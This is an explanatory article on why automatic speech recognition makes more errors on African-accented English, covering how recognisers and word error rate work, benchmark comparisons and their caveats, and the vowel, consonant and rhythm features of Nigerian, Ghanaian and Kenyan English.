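# Why Speech Recognition Fails on African-Accented English, and What the Failure Costs

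## Speech recognition, African-accented English and how errors are counted

Speech recognition, or automatic speech recognition (ASR), is software that turns recorded speech into text. Phone assistants, video captions, hospital dictation and automated telephone lines depend on it. Systems that make few errors on standard American or British English make many more on African-accented English, the English spoken by people from African countries. To understand this difference, it helps to know how the software turns sound into written sentences and how researchers measure its mistakes.

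### From sound wave to sentence

Suppose a doctor in Lagos dictates "give the patient fifteen milligrams twice daily". The computer stores the sound from the microphone as a long row of numbers. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that many later systems build on, uses 16,000 of them per second. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), Whisper cuts the recording into overlapping slices, each 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. For each slice, it measures the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands. If the doctor takes three seconds, the sentence becomes about 300 slices, and nothing in them yet marks where one word stops and the next begins.

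The slices go into the encoder, a neural network that turns them into a shorter sequence of number lists. Whisper's encoder produces one list for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Each list reflects both its own moment of sound and the sound around it, which is useful because the same vowel is pronounced differently depending on the sounds next to it.

A second network, the decoder, produces the text. It works piece by piece, a piece being a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At every step it computes a probability for each piece in its vocabulary, using the encoder's output and the text already written. After "give the patient", say, "fifteen" and "fifty" both get a fair share of the probability and "giraffe" gets almost none. The software adds a probable piece and goes round again until the decoder produces an end marker. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech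 Recognition*, a survey of such systems, write the procedure as a product, where X is the sound and cᵢ is the i-th piece of text:

P(c₁ … c_L | X) = ∏ P(cᵢ | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁, X)

An early mistake can therefore do damage twice, since the wrong piece becomes part of the context for everything after it.

Older recognisers split this work between separately built parts. The formula behind them is still the clearest way to see what goes into a transcript:

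P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability that the doctor said these words, given the recording. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which also divides by the probability of the recording, but that is the same for every candidate sentence and doesn't affect which one is most probable. The first factor on the right came from an acoustic model, which used a pronunciation dictionary to score how well the recording fitted a candidate sentence. The second came from a language model, which scored how likely the sentence was without using the recording.

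Suppose the doctor's pronunciation scores 0.6 as a match for "fifteen" and 0.4 for "fifty". But "fifty milligrams" appeared more often in the text used to train the language model, so the word probabilities are 0.3 for "fifteen" and 0.7 for "fifty". Multiplying the two factors gives 0.18 for "fifteen" and 0.28 for "fifty", so the system prints "fifty" even though "fifteen" fits the sound better.

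A modern recogniser does both jobs in one network, trained on recordings paired with transcripts. Developers don't have to build a separate P(words), but the network still learns word probabilities, which Prabhavalkar and colleagues call an internal language model. This model comes only from the training transcripts, so when new speech is of a different kind, the recogniser's scores still depend heavily on the wording of those transcripts. One remedy in their survey is to estimate the internal model, subtract its contribution, and add that of a language model for the new material.

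Radford and colleagues ran into a small case of this. Many of Whisper's training transcripts included the speaker's name, and early versions of Whisper added plausible names that were almost always wrong, because thirty seconds of audio rarely reveals who is speaking. A short round of further training on transcripts without names stopped this.

The text side of these systems has grown since. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares recognisers on 12 sets of recordings, and by March 2026 it listed 86 systems. The systems with the lowest average error rates in English join a Conformer, a newer encoder design, either to a decoder of Whisper's general type or to a large language model already trained on huge amounts of plain text. Some faster designs label each slice of sound without using the text written so far, and the best of those ranked 34th. Knowledge of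 likely wording therefore seems to help on the English in those tests, but that doesn't establish whether it helps a speaker whose wording and pronunciation are rare in the training material.

### Whose English

Everyone speaks with an accent. Linguists use the word for pronunciation, including rhythm and melody, and keep "dialect" for varieties that also differ in grammar and vocabulary. Markl and Lai (2023), in *Everyone has an accent*, read two decades of speech-technology papers and found some that called certain speakers "unaccented", which usually means only that the speaker uses the local standard. Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, examined 22 papers and found that more than a quarter treated accent as something that some people lack. They also argue that an accent depends on who is listening, because people best understand the accents they have practice hearing.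 A listener in Accra, for example, may notice a Texan's accent much more than a Ghanaian newsreader's.

African-accented English is a rough label for many accents and varieties of English. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) traces them to colonial rule, which imposed English in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa on people who already spoke languages such as Akan, Ga, Swahili and Zulu. Many speakers learned English as a second or third language, and the sounds of their first language shape how they pronounce it. Others grew up with English, often alongside another language, and are native speakers of Nigerian or Kenyan English, just as Australians are of Australian English. Migrants take these accents to cities such as London and Houston, where someone who arrived at age six will probably sound different from someone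 who arrived at thirty.

Researchers have not settled how finely to divide the family. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of recordings with correct transcripts on which researchers compare systems, that covers 108 accents from 11 countries. Even that is coarse by the standards of Markl and Lai, who point out that people with the same first language still vary widely in a second one, depending on where, when and how they learned it. Nigerian Pidgin and Liberian Kolokwa fall outside the family because they are creoles, languages with their own grammars that grew out of contact between English and African languages.

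African American English is distinct from African-accented English, though the names are easily confused. It is a group of varieties that many Black Americans speak, usually from childhood, with its own sounds and grammar. "She be working", for instance, means that she works regularly and does not indicate whether she is working now. Its rules are as consistent as those of any other dialect, as Prinos and colleagues stress. A Ghanaian engineer in Atlanta and a Black colleague born there may differ in their vowels, rhythm and grammar. The two groups do have some historical connections. Black American settlers took their English to Liberia in the nineteenth century, and it influenced the creole there.

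A test on African American speakers therefore does not measure how well a system handles Kenyan English, though researchers sometimes use results for one group to support claims about the other. Ashungafac and colleagues, writing about Africa, cite a finding about African American speakers as evidence of what happens when test recordings come mostly from North America and Britain. They cite it alongside a second study that did include people from sub-Saharan Africa.

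### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate, or WER. A person first writes down what the speaker said, and this becomes the reference transcript. A program then lines up the system's transcript with the reference and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. A wrong word is a substitution (S), a missing word a deletion (D), and an extra word an insertion (I). With N as the number of words in the reference,

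WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the system transcribes the Lagos doctor's instruction as "give the patient fifty milligrams twice daily", it makes one substitution in a seven-word reference, so the WER is 1/7, or 14.3%. But that wrong word, "fifty", more than triples the dose.

Suppose another system writes "give patient fifteen milligrams two times daily". It has dropped "the", put "two" for "twice" and added "times", which makes three errors and a WER of 42.9%. By this measure the second transcript is three times as bad as the first, even though it is the one a nurse could safely act on.

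WER can exceed 100%, so it is not the share of words that the system got wrong. N counts only the words in the reference, but the system can insert any number of extra words. If a patient answers "malaria" and the system writes "my area", that is one substitution and one insertion against a single reference word, or 200%. One system reached 130% on the Nigerian doctor-patient conversations in AfriSpeech-MultiBench. When a recording contains no speech, N is zero and WER is undefined. Ashungafac and colleagues replace any empty transcript with a dummy word so that they can calculate WER.

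If the WER is 5% for one group of speakers and 25% for another, the second group's rate can be described as 20 percentage points higher or five times as high. Both descriptions are correct, but they leave different impressions, so comparisons between groups need some care.

The dose example shows the best-known weakness of WER: it counts every word equally, however serious the consequences of getting it wrong. Cunningham and colleagues add that the measure assumes a single correct transcript, even where several would be legitimate. Prinos and colleagues point out that the people who write these transcripts, like all listeners, do best with accents they know. If a transcriber in Ohio mishears a word from a Ugandan speaker and the system gets it right, the system's correct word is counted as an error.

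WER also counts a nearly correct word as fully wrong. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, compared WER with finer measures on two Nigerian languages, Yoruba and Uneme, with American English as a baseline. On Yoruba, their best system had a WER of 78.8%, but its error rate was 30.5% when counted by letters and 15.1% when counted by features of the sounds, such as whether a consonant is nasal. Many of the wrong words were therefore nearly right. The finer measures help a developer see how much the system has learned, but a small error can still matter to a patient, for example if "fifteen" is transcribed as "fifty". Measures that compare the meaning of two transcripts agree better with human judgments than WER does, according to *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026), but WER remains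 the standard.

### Cleaning up the text before the count

Suppose a third system correctly writes "Give the patient 15 milligrams twice daily." If the reference is in lowercase, has no punctuation and spells out the number, a program that compares the two exactly as written counts "Give", "15" and "daily." as wrong and reports an error rate of 42.9%. Researchers therefore clean up both transcripts before comparing them, a step called normalisation.

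Most studies of recent systems use the rules that Radford and colleagues published with Whisper, or similar ones. The rules for English delete six hesitation sounds, including "um" and "mhm", expand contractions, turn number words into digits, and change British spellings to American ones. The spelling rule matters for African English because writers in the former British colonies mostly use spellings such as "colour" and "anaemia".

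Cleaning up transcripts before scoring can lower the WER substantially. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), the average WER was 21.83% with no clean-up. Lowercasing the text and removing punctuation reduced it to 11.29%, and a fuller set of rules based on Whisper's reduced it to 10.16%. About half of the apparent errors were differences in capitals and punctuation. On harder material, more of the errors are real. In *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025), clean-up lowered the WER of Whisper's large model on the speech of airline and other pilots from 68.49% to 52.08%, and further clean-up made little difference.

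The rules also introduce errors. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, applied Whisper's rules to pairs of sentences that differ only in how they are written. Comparing "The meeting is at 10 am" with "The meeting is at 10 a.m." gave an error rate of 29%, because the rules split "a.m." into two words. Comparing "One hundred, two, one, one" with the same series in digits gave 400%, because the rules joined the number words into the single number 10211. People read out phone and account numbers this way.

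Writing numbers as digits also changes the denominator of the error rate. "The clinic opened in nineteen eighty four" has seven words, so one mistake elsewhere in the sentence gives an error rate of 14.3%. If the year is written as 1984, the sentence has five words and the same mistake gives 20%. In one of Kacprzak and Fraś's tests, on English speeches from the European Parliament, the treatment of numbers reversed the ranking of ordinary Whisper and a version they had prompted to spell numbers out. Against a spelled-out reference, the prompted version had a slightly lower error rate, 8.38% compared with 8.46% for ordinary Whisper. After they converted the numbers in both the reference and the transcripts, the prompted version had the higher rate, 8.36% compared with 7.87%.

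Scores from two studies are comparable only if both cleaned the text in the same way. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that Whisper's cleaning rules may suit Whisper's style of writing better than that of its competitors, because they wrote the rules by looking for places where WER had penalized Whisper unfairly. Ashungafac and colleagues also apply these rules, after first removing fillers and 32 ways of writing "[inaudible]" and turning number words into digits.

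In the dictated dose, the clean-up handles the number correctly, so "fifteen" becomes "15" in both the reference transcript and the system's output. But none of Whisper's published rules covers units of measurement. If the system writes "15 mg", "mg" counts as a substitution for "milligrams", and the WER is 14.3%, the same as when the system writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen".

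## How large the accuracy gap is

Whisper-large-v3, one of the larger versions of OpenAI's recogniser, has a word error rate (WER) of 2.01% on LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark made from audiobooks. On AfriSpeech-200, which contains recordings of people from 13 African countries reading English aloud, its WER is 26.49%, or more than one error for every four words, compared with one in fifty on LibriSpeech. Both figures come from Ashungafac and colleagues, who built AfriSpeech-MultiBench. The gap is 24 percentage points, or a factor of 13, but the two datasets differ in much more than accent.

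### AfriSpeech-MultiBench

The benchmark contains 79 hours of English from seven collections. AfriSpeech-200 has clips of general and clinical texts, each about ten seconds long. Another has about 50 unscripted two-person conversations. A third has 36 hours of parliamentary debate from Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, with background noise and members talking over one another. The other four contain simulated medical consultations, spoken names and numbers, customer-service calls, and a mixture of recordings sorted by country.

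Ashungafac and colleagues ran 19 systems on this material without training them further for the test. Several came from the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard in July 2025. They also reported scores on seven standard benchmarks for the systems that anyone can download. The table below gives the WER, in percent, for nine of the 19 systems. VoxPopuli consists of speeches in the European Parliament, and AMI of recorded meetings. A dash means the paper gives no score.

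| System | LibriSpeech | VoxPopuli | AMI | AfriSpeech-200 | African dialogues | African parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 (OpenAI) | 2.01 | 9.54 | 15.95 | 26.49 | 13.49 | 19.99 |
| Distil-Whisper 3.5 | 2.37 | 8.04 | 14.63 | 27.58 | 11.50 | 18.00 |
| Parakeet 0.6B (NVIDIA) | 1.69 | 5.95 | 11.16 | 30.20 | 11.23 | 18.45 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B (NVIDIA) | 1.61 | 5.66 | 10.19 | 29.87 | 96.64 | 18.18 |
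| Granite 3.3 2B (IBM) | 1.64 | 6.55 | 10.22 | 34.38 | 99.59 | 20.67 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | – | – | – | 24.66 | 15.03 | 64.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | – | – | – | 26.54 | 12.48 | 19.42 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | – | – | – | 28.41 | 13.29 | 18.75 |
| Sahara V2 (Intron) | – | – | – | 11.83 | 12.02 | 13.01 |

On AfriSpeech-200, every system except the two versions of Sahara made at least 20 errors per hundred words. Scores on standard benchmarks were a poor guide to these results. Parakeet beat Whisper on all three standard benchmarks in the table, but Whisper made fewer errors on AfriSpeech-200. A hospital in Kampala that chose dictation software by its standard benchmark scores could easily end up with the less accurate system for its staff.

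The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. For example, the text gives Distil-Whisper's score on parliamentary speech as 11.5%, but in the tables that is its score on the dialogues, and its parliamentary score is 18.00%.

### What the multiples depend on

Ashungafac and colleagues put the gap at two to five times in their results and five to ten times in their conclusion. The multiple depends heavily on which standard benchmark is used for comparison. Whisper-large-v3's word error rates on the seven standard benchmarks range from 2.01% to 15.95%, with a mean of 7.94%. Its error rate on AfriSpeech-200 is 13 times the lowest of these, 3.3 times the mean and 1.7 times the highest.

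LibriSpeech gives the largest multiples because it is easy to transcribe. Each recording has one person reading from a book, and good systems now get nearly every word right. When the error rate is that low, a small change in it has a large effect on the ratio. If a developer cut the LibriSpeech rate from 2% to 1% and the rate for African speakers stayed at 26%, the multiple would double from 13 to 26, although the gap would grow by only one percentage point.

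Comparing similar kinds of speech is fairer. VoxPopuli and the African parliamentary recordings both contain political speeches and debate. The five systems in the table with scores on both have error rates 2.1 to 3.2 times as high on the African recordings, a difference of 10 to 14 percentage points. Even this comparison probably overstates the effect of accent, because the African recordings are noisy and speakers overlap.

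The gap may disappear in conversation. Whisper-large-v3 scores 15.95% on the AMI meetings and slightly better, 13.49%, on the African dialogues. Parakeet's two scores are almost equal. But meetings with several people are harder to transcribe than conversations between two, and most of the AMI speakers are non-native, so these scores don't rule out that African accents cause errors in conversation. The African figure is also a little uncertain. In a separate breakdown of medical speech, Ashungafac and colleagues list Whisper at 17.22% under the same dataset name, perhaps because that breakdown covers only the medical conversations.

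### Scores near 100%

Granite and Canary-Qwen have error rates of almost 100% on the dialogues, but accent is unlikely to be the reason. Both have error rates of around 20% on the parliamentary clips, which are noisier but last only about 16 seconds each. The dialogues average more than eight minutes, and Ashungafac and colleagues did not split the recordings into shorter pieces before transcribing them.

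A blank transcript has a WER of 100%, because every word in the reference counts as a deletion. One would therefore expect a score like 99.59% from a system that transcribed the first few seconds of a long conversation and then stopped. This explanation is a guess, because the published figures don't separate deletions from other errors, but it fits the pattern better than the system having misrecognized nearly every word.

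These failures matter to anyone who wants to transcribe a long conversation, and they also distort averages. The mean WER of all 19 systems on the dialogues is 34.3%, while the median is 15.0%. Because a few collapsed transcripts raise the mean, it is a poor measure of how well a typical system transcribes the speakers.

### Differences between countries

Whisper-large-v3 had its lowest error rates on speech from Uganda (16.16%) and Kenya (16.70%), followed by South Africa (19.85%), North Africa (20.72%) and Rwanda (21.18%). Its highest were on speech from Nigeria (26.53%) and Ghana (27.22%). So the gap between two groups of African speakers can be as large as the gap between speech from African and European parliaments.

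The contrast between Kenya and Nigeria is the most consistent. In the country table, 16 of the 19 rows other than Sahara V2 show a lower error rate for Kenya than for Nigeria. Sahara V2 is excluded because its printed country scores largely repeat its scores on separate datasets. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, has an error rate of 17.59% for Kenya and 26.41% for Nigeria. In their discussion, Ashungafac and colleagues give average rates "as low as 12-18%" for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but the averages in their table are 24.36% for Kenya and 21.25% for Uganda.

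However, the country scores also reflect what people were saying and where. The recordings in this comparison include read passages, parliamentary debates and lists of names, in a mix that varies by country. GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate is about 60% for Ghana, Kenya and South Africa and 40% for Nigeria, but only about 15% for Uganda and Rwanda. The first four are the only countries that supplied parliamentary recordings, on which its error rate was 64.39%. Its high error rate for Kenya is therefore mostly due to those recordings, not to Kenyan accents.

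Some of the samples are also tiny. Sixteen of the 20 scores for Rwanda are multiples of 1/255. Whisper's 21.18%, for example, is 54/255, and GPT-4o's 15.69% is 40/255. The Rwandan reference transcripts therefore almost certainly contain only 255 words, or roughly two minutes of speech. Two or three speakers could have produced all of it, so the results are almost no evidence of how well these systems recognize Rwandan English in general.

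### AfriVox and the problem of old test sets

A second benchmark has similar results, partly because it reuses the same recordings. *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 63 hours of African-accented English from about 2,455 speakers. Most of the material comes from AfriSpeech-200 and the four parliaments. Whisper's score on AfriSpeech-200 is again 26.49%, so *AfriVox* should not count as independent confirmation of the first paper.

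The two papers don't agree on every system, though. NVIDIA's Parakeet 1.1B scores 28.45% on AfriSpeech-200 in AfriSpeech-MultiBench and 34.96% in AfriVox. The researchers cleaned up the transcripts differently before counting errors, which may explain some of the gap. Since the same system's results on the same collection can differ by more than six points, small differences between systems may not mean much.

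AfriVox also includes recordings from two older public collections. NCHLT contains South African speech, and Common Voice contains sentences read aloud by volunteers, of whom AfriVox includes only the African speakers. Whisper-large-v3 scores 10.10% on NCHLT and 12.54% on Common Voice, compared with 26.49% on AfriSpeech-200 and 19.29% on the parliamentary recordings. Awobade and colleagues suspect that developers had already used the older recordings for training. A system trained on a test recording may reproduce the words partly from memory.

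That is plausible, but the older sets may just be easier. The NCHLT portion has eight speakers with one accent, and the Common Voice portion lasts less than seven minutes. AfriSpeech-200, by contrast, includes clinical texts full of words that are rare in ordinary speech, and Whisper's error rate on that part is 32.59%. Without knowing what each developer trained on, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from memorization and how much from harder material.

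Developers may also have trained on LibriSpeech, which has been public since 2015, or on the audiobooks it came from. If so, the 2% baseline is too low, and every multiple based on it is too high. Awobade and colleagues use this baseline when they report that error rates on African-accented English are 10 to 15 times as high as on standard benchmarks. They name NCHLT as one of the collections behind that claim, but Whisper's error rate on NCHLT is only five times its rate on LibriSpeech.

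### Who made the tests

Intron, a Nigerian company, sells Sahara, the system with the best results on most of AfriSpeech-MultiBench. The benchmark's five authors all work for Intron, as do three of AfriVox's nine authors. Tobi Olatunji, Intron's founder and chief executive, is an author of both papers. Intron also released four of the benchmark's seven collections under its own name.

Intron uses such results in its marketing. TechCabal's *Nigerian AI startup Intron expands speech recognition platform to 57 languages* (2026) reports the company's claims that Sahara V2 outperforms systems from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft on data that Intron selected. Olatunji told TechCabal that Intron had made its datasets available "so anyone can test global models on African speech".

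This interest affects some results more than others. Whisper's score on AfriSpeech-200 is fairly reliable, because the recordings and the system are both public and anyone can repeat the test. Sahara's lead is less reliable, because a company that collects its own African speech, trains a system on it and then assembles the test is likely to have training and test recordings that resemble each other, even if no recording appears in both. Such a company also has reason to pick tests on which its competitors do badly. The results don't all favour Sahara, however, since Parakeet and Distil-Whisper both have slightly lower error rates than Sahara V2 on the dialogues.

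### Tests by researchers outside Intron

*Transcribing Diverse Voices* (Weilinghoff, 2025) is the most serious challenge to the large multiples. Weilinghoff, a linguist, ran six sizes of Whisper on recordings from the International Corpus of English, which collects the same kinds of speech in different countries. This avoids comparing audiobooks from one country with parliamentary debates from another. He used 25 hours of recordings from 60 Nigerian and 60 Scottish files in 12 categories, including broadcast news, class lessons, parliamentary debates and legal cross-examinations.

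With Whisper-large-v3, the mean WER was 29% for the Nigerian files and 26% for the Scottish ones. The Nigerian figure is close to the 26.49% on AfriSpeech-200. Both figures are high partly because the reference transcripts include hesitations and false starts, which Whisper often leaves out. Comparing the Nigerian result only with a LibriSpeech score would suggest that accent had multiplied the errors by 14, but the Nigerian rate is only 1.1 times the Scottish one.

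Weilinghoff then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each factor while accounting for other differences in how hard the recordings are to transcribe. Whisper's model size, recording quality, speech type and the number of speakers had significant effects, but country had no significant effect (p = 0.28).

That result is weak evidence of equality, because the study had only 60 files per country and their WERs ranged from almost zero to above 100%. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations puts the true difference for Whisper-large-v3 between 6 points in favour of the Nigerian files and 12 points in favour of the Scottish ones. The study is therefore compatible with no gap, and with one as large as Whisper's 10-point difference between the European and African parliaments. Scottish speakers are also an imperfect baseline, since developers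 build mainly for standard American and southern British English.

The gap was much larger with the smallest version of Whisper, which had an error rate of 54% on the Nigerian files and 32% on the Scottish ones. With larger versions, the Nigerian rate fell by 25 points and the Scottish rate by only 6. Nigerian speakers therefore lose more accuracy when an app uses a small model to save money or run on a cheap phone.

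In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, a study of question-answering software, Bao (2026) had synthetic voices read the same questions in American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents, using 1,000 questions from each of three collections. Whisper-large-v3 then transcribed the audio. The Nigerian voice had the highest error rate on all three collections: 14.5% compared with 9.4% for the American voice on the first, 17.1% compared with 13.6% on the second, and 7.9% compared with 5.2% on the third. The gap is about 3 to 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

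Every voice read the same text without background noise, so differences in wording and recording conditions can't explain the gap. But there was only one voice per accent, and a synthetic Nigerian voice may be easier to transcribe than most real Nigerian speakers. When Bao ran Whisper on 500 recordings of real Nigerian speakers, the mean WER was 28.9% and the median 22.0%. Those recordings contained different sentences and had no American counterpart, so they don't measure a gap, but the error rate is close to Intron's and comes from a test that Intron did not run.

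For Whisper-large-v3, then, accent alone probably adds several errors per hundred words, perhaps ten, rather than the 24 that the comparison with audiobooks suggests. The larger figure is still relevant because a Ghanaian user also talks about Ghanaian people and places, often in a noisy room, and so gets more errors than the accent alone would cause.

### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

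Most of these results concern systems from 2025 or earlier. Researchers tested newer systems on African speech in 2026, but mainly on African languages. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 52 models on 39 African languages. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) included Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had an average WER of 32.13% on unscripted speech in 14 African languages. In August 2026, IT-Online reported Intron's own comparison of a newer version of Sahara with Gemini 3.6 on speech that mixes languages. None of these scores shows how well the newest systems handle accented English, because a system can be poor at Yoruba and good at Nigerian English.

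In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues examined whether the accuracy gap between accents shrank with each new release. They tested 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual, on eight datasets that the developers had not used in their own evaluations. For each dataset, they calculated the gap as the average error rate for the accent with the most errors minus the rate for standard American English, or for standard southern British English in a dataset from Britain and Ireland.

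The gap narrowed significantly in two of the eight datasets. In one, systems recognized Vietnamese-accented English least accurately, and the best system for that accent still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the least accurately recognized accent was Irish English, and the gap had started widening again in the last few releases. Across all eight datasets, the average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese English.

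Neither of the two datasets that improved includes accents from sub-Saharan Africa. One has speakers of Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese, and the other has speakers from Britain and Ireland. The study's clearest African evidence comes from native speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. They appear in four of the datasets, all taken from one collection of recordings of students at Northwestern University in the US. In two of those four, both of short sentences, Nkore speakers had the highest error rate of any group, and the gap did not shrink significantly.

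In those two datasets, Nkore speakers also had larger average setbacks than any other group. Metzger and colleagues measured how much the error rate rose whenever a later system did worse than an earlier one. For example, if three successive systems have error rates of 10%, 25% and 15%, the second is 15 points worse than the first and the third is 5 points worse than the first, so the average setback is 10 points. The average for Nkore speakers was 12.2 points in one set of short sentences and 14.4 in the other, compared with 2.3 and 2.6 for American speakers.

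The biggest setback came with MMS, which Meta released in 2023 to cover more than a thousand languages. On one set of sentences, its error rate for Nkore speakers was 65 points higher than the previous Whisper version's. Smaller setbacks came later. An early version of Whisper correctly transcribed a Nkore speaker's "the salt shaker is empty", but NVIDIA's Canary, from 2025, transcribed it as "the sword sheikah is empty".

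The Northwestern collection has 102 non-native speakers of 21 languages, or about five per language, so the result for Nkore-accented English rests on a few Ugandan students. Picking the worst accent in each dataset also makes the gap look larger than it would for a typical non-native speaker. The 16 systems aren't successive versions of one product, and MMS did badly on some English accents partly because Meta wanted it to cover many languages. None of this is evidence that the gap closes by itself, but the study can't show whether it has narrowed for Nigerians, Ghanaians or Kenyans, since it includes no separate group for any of them.

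Metzger and colleagues also offer an explanation for the setbacks. Developers use benchmarks to show progress and to check that a new system hasn't become worse at something the old one did well. They notice before release if a new version does worse on American audiobooks, but they will notice a decline on Ugandan English only if someone has tested it.

Such tests are rare. In the technical reports for the same systems, the researchers counted 61 evaluations on English or multilingual benchmarks. Only 12 used a benchmark whose creators had explicitly considered accents, and even those 12 provide little evidence about African accents. One of the benchmarks is the English part of VoxPopuli, whose accented speech comes from Europeans. Others consist of company earnings calls or the AMI meetings. Meta reported results on five benchmarks for Omnilingual, the newest system in the study, but none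 of them was designed to test accents in English.

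## How differences in pronunciation become wrong words

A recogniser learns from its training recordings which sounds go with which words. If nearly everyone in those recordings says "leave" and "live" with clearly different vowels, the system learns to rely on that difference and is likely to confuse the two words when someone says them alike. Many speakers of African-accented English say them alike, or nearly so. This explanation fits how the software works. Linguists have described the accents in detail, but few researchers have tested sound by sound how they affect transcripts of African speakers.

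### Vowels

Linguists label English vowels with example words. FLEECE is the vowel in "leave" and "sheep", and KIT is the one in "live" and "ship". Phoneticians call FLEECE tense and KIT lax. The tongue sits higher and further forward for FLEECE, and the vowel usually lasts longer. GOOSE, as in "pool", and FOOT, as in "pull", are another tense/lax pair.

Okpala, Chukwu and Udoh (2026), in *Phonetic Variation in Nigerian Spoken English*, review earlier research and report that both pairs tend to merge in Nigerian English. The vowels of "cat" and "calm" merge too, as do those of "cot" and "caught". That leaves roughly nine vowels, fewer than in Received Pronunciation, the traditional British standard.

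These differences depend partly on the speaker's first language. Josiah and Soneye report in *Peculiar Patterns of Juxtapositional Assimilations in Educated Nigerian Spoken English Variety* that most Nigerian languages have no contrast like the one between KIT and FLEECE, but that Hausa does. A Hausa speaker therefore has a model for keeping "leave" and "live" apart. Yoruba speakers often pronounce FLEECE closer to KIT, as Okpala and colleagues note, whereas the merged Nigerian vowel is more commonly described as close to FLEECE. Igbo speakers often have trouble with central vowels, such as the one in "bird", because Igbo has none.

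Linguists disagree about whether the pairs have merged completely. Earlier linguists described Western Nigerian English, the variety of Yoruba speakers, as having no tense/lax contrast, mostly based on measuring each vowel only at its midpoint. For *Variation in the formant of ethno-regional varieties in Nigerian English vowels* (2025), Amoniyan had 75 university-educated Yoruba speakers, 25 each from the west, east and north of Nigeria, read a passage and a word list. Amoniyan then measured the formants of their vowels, the resonant frequencies that give a vowel its quality, at nine points. Two vowels with the same formants at the midpoint can still differ at the start or end.

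Amoniyan concludes that the contrast exists, but the results support only a weaker claim. In a direct comparison, how far the formants moved during each vowel did not differ significantly between KIT and FLEECE (p = 0.097) or between FOOT and GOOSE (p = 0.09). KIT and FLEECE differed significantly only when the analysis also took speakers' ages into account. Their average positions were almost the same. On the Bark scale, where equal steps sound roughly equal, they were 0.04 apart on the first formant and 0.11 apart on the second, while KIT and the vowel of "bath" were more than 2 apart on the first. Some of these speakers probably do make a slight difference between "leave" and "live", but Amoniyan didn't test whether a listener or a recogniser could use it.

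The FLEECE and KIT vowels also commonly sound the same in Ghana, in Kenya and among Black South Africans who learned English as a second language. These varieties differ in other vowels. A Ghanaian's "bird" may sound close to "bed", while a Kenyan's may be closer to "bad". In southern Nigeria, "cut" often has a vowel like the one in "cot", but most Kenyans use a vowel closer to "a". White South Africans who grew up with English pronounce "leave" and "live" differently, and their "bad" can sound like "bed" to a foreigner.

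Even a shared merger may be less uniform than it looks. Kpogo and Chang (2026) explain that Twi, a major language of Ghana, has pairs of vowels that are acoustically similar to English tense/lax pairs, although speakers form them differently. A Twi speaker could in principle carry some of the contrast within these pairs into English.

A diphthong is a vowel that glides from one quality to another, as in "straight" or "coach". Josiah and Soneye count only three in Nigerian English, those of "my", "now" and "boy". Most of its speakers say "case" and "coach" with a single, roughly steady vowel, as do many Ghanaians, Kenyans and Black South Africans. *Variation in the formant dynamics of southeastern Nigerian English diphthongs* found that in Igbo-influenced English, even the diphthongs that had become single vowels kept some movement.

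### Consonants and rhythm

Few African languages have the two "th" sounds of English. In Nigeria, Yoruba and Igbo speakers tend to begin "think" with a "t" and "this" with a "d", while Hausa speakers tend to use "s" and "z".

Many Nigerian languages build syllables from one consonant and one vowel, so their speakers often simplify English consonant clusters. They may drop a consonant, so that "test" becomes "tes", or put a vowel between the consonants. Okpala and colleagues add that more educated speakers tend to do this less.

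Sounds also change where words meet. Josiah and Soneye asked 100 final-year students at five Nigerian universities, from 19 language groups, to read seven short phrases. For "this year", 66 of them said something like "dis-ee-eh", with "d" for "th" and a full vowel in place of the "y". For "coach him", 59 dropped the "h" and ran the words together as "kotchim", which leaves a recogniser with fewer cues to the word boundary than a British pronunciation would.

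American and British speakers weaken most unstressed vowels, so the first and last vowels of "banana" are shorter and less distinct than the middle one. Nigerians more often give every syllable a full vowel, which makes the syllables more equal in length. Linguists have traditionally called this rhythm syllable-timed and the rhythm of American English stress-timed. Okpala and colleagues report that there is still disagreement over whether "syllable-timed" fits Nigerian English.

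Stress and pitch also vary across the continent, so developers can't model a single "African intonation." Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Twi and Zulu are tonal languages, in which pitch distinguishes words, and their speakers may carry some of these habits into English. Swahili, widely spoken in Kenya, has no tones and regularly stresses the second-to-last syllable.

### "I want to leave now"

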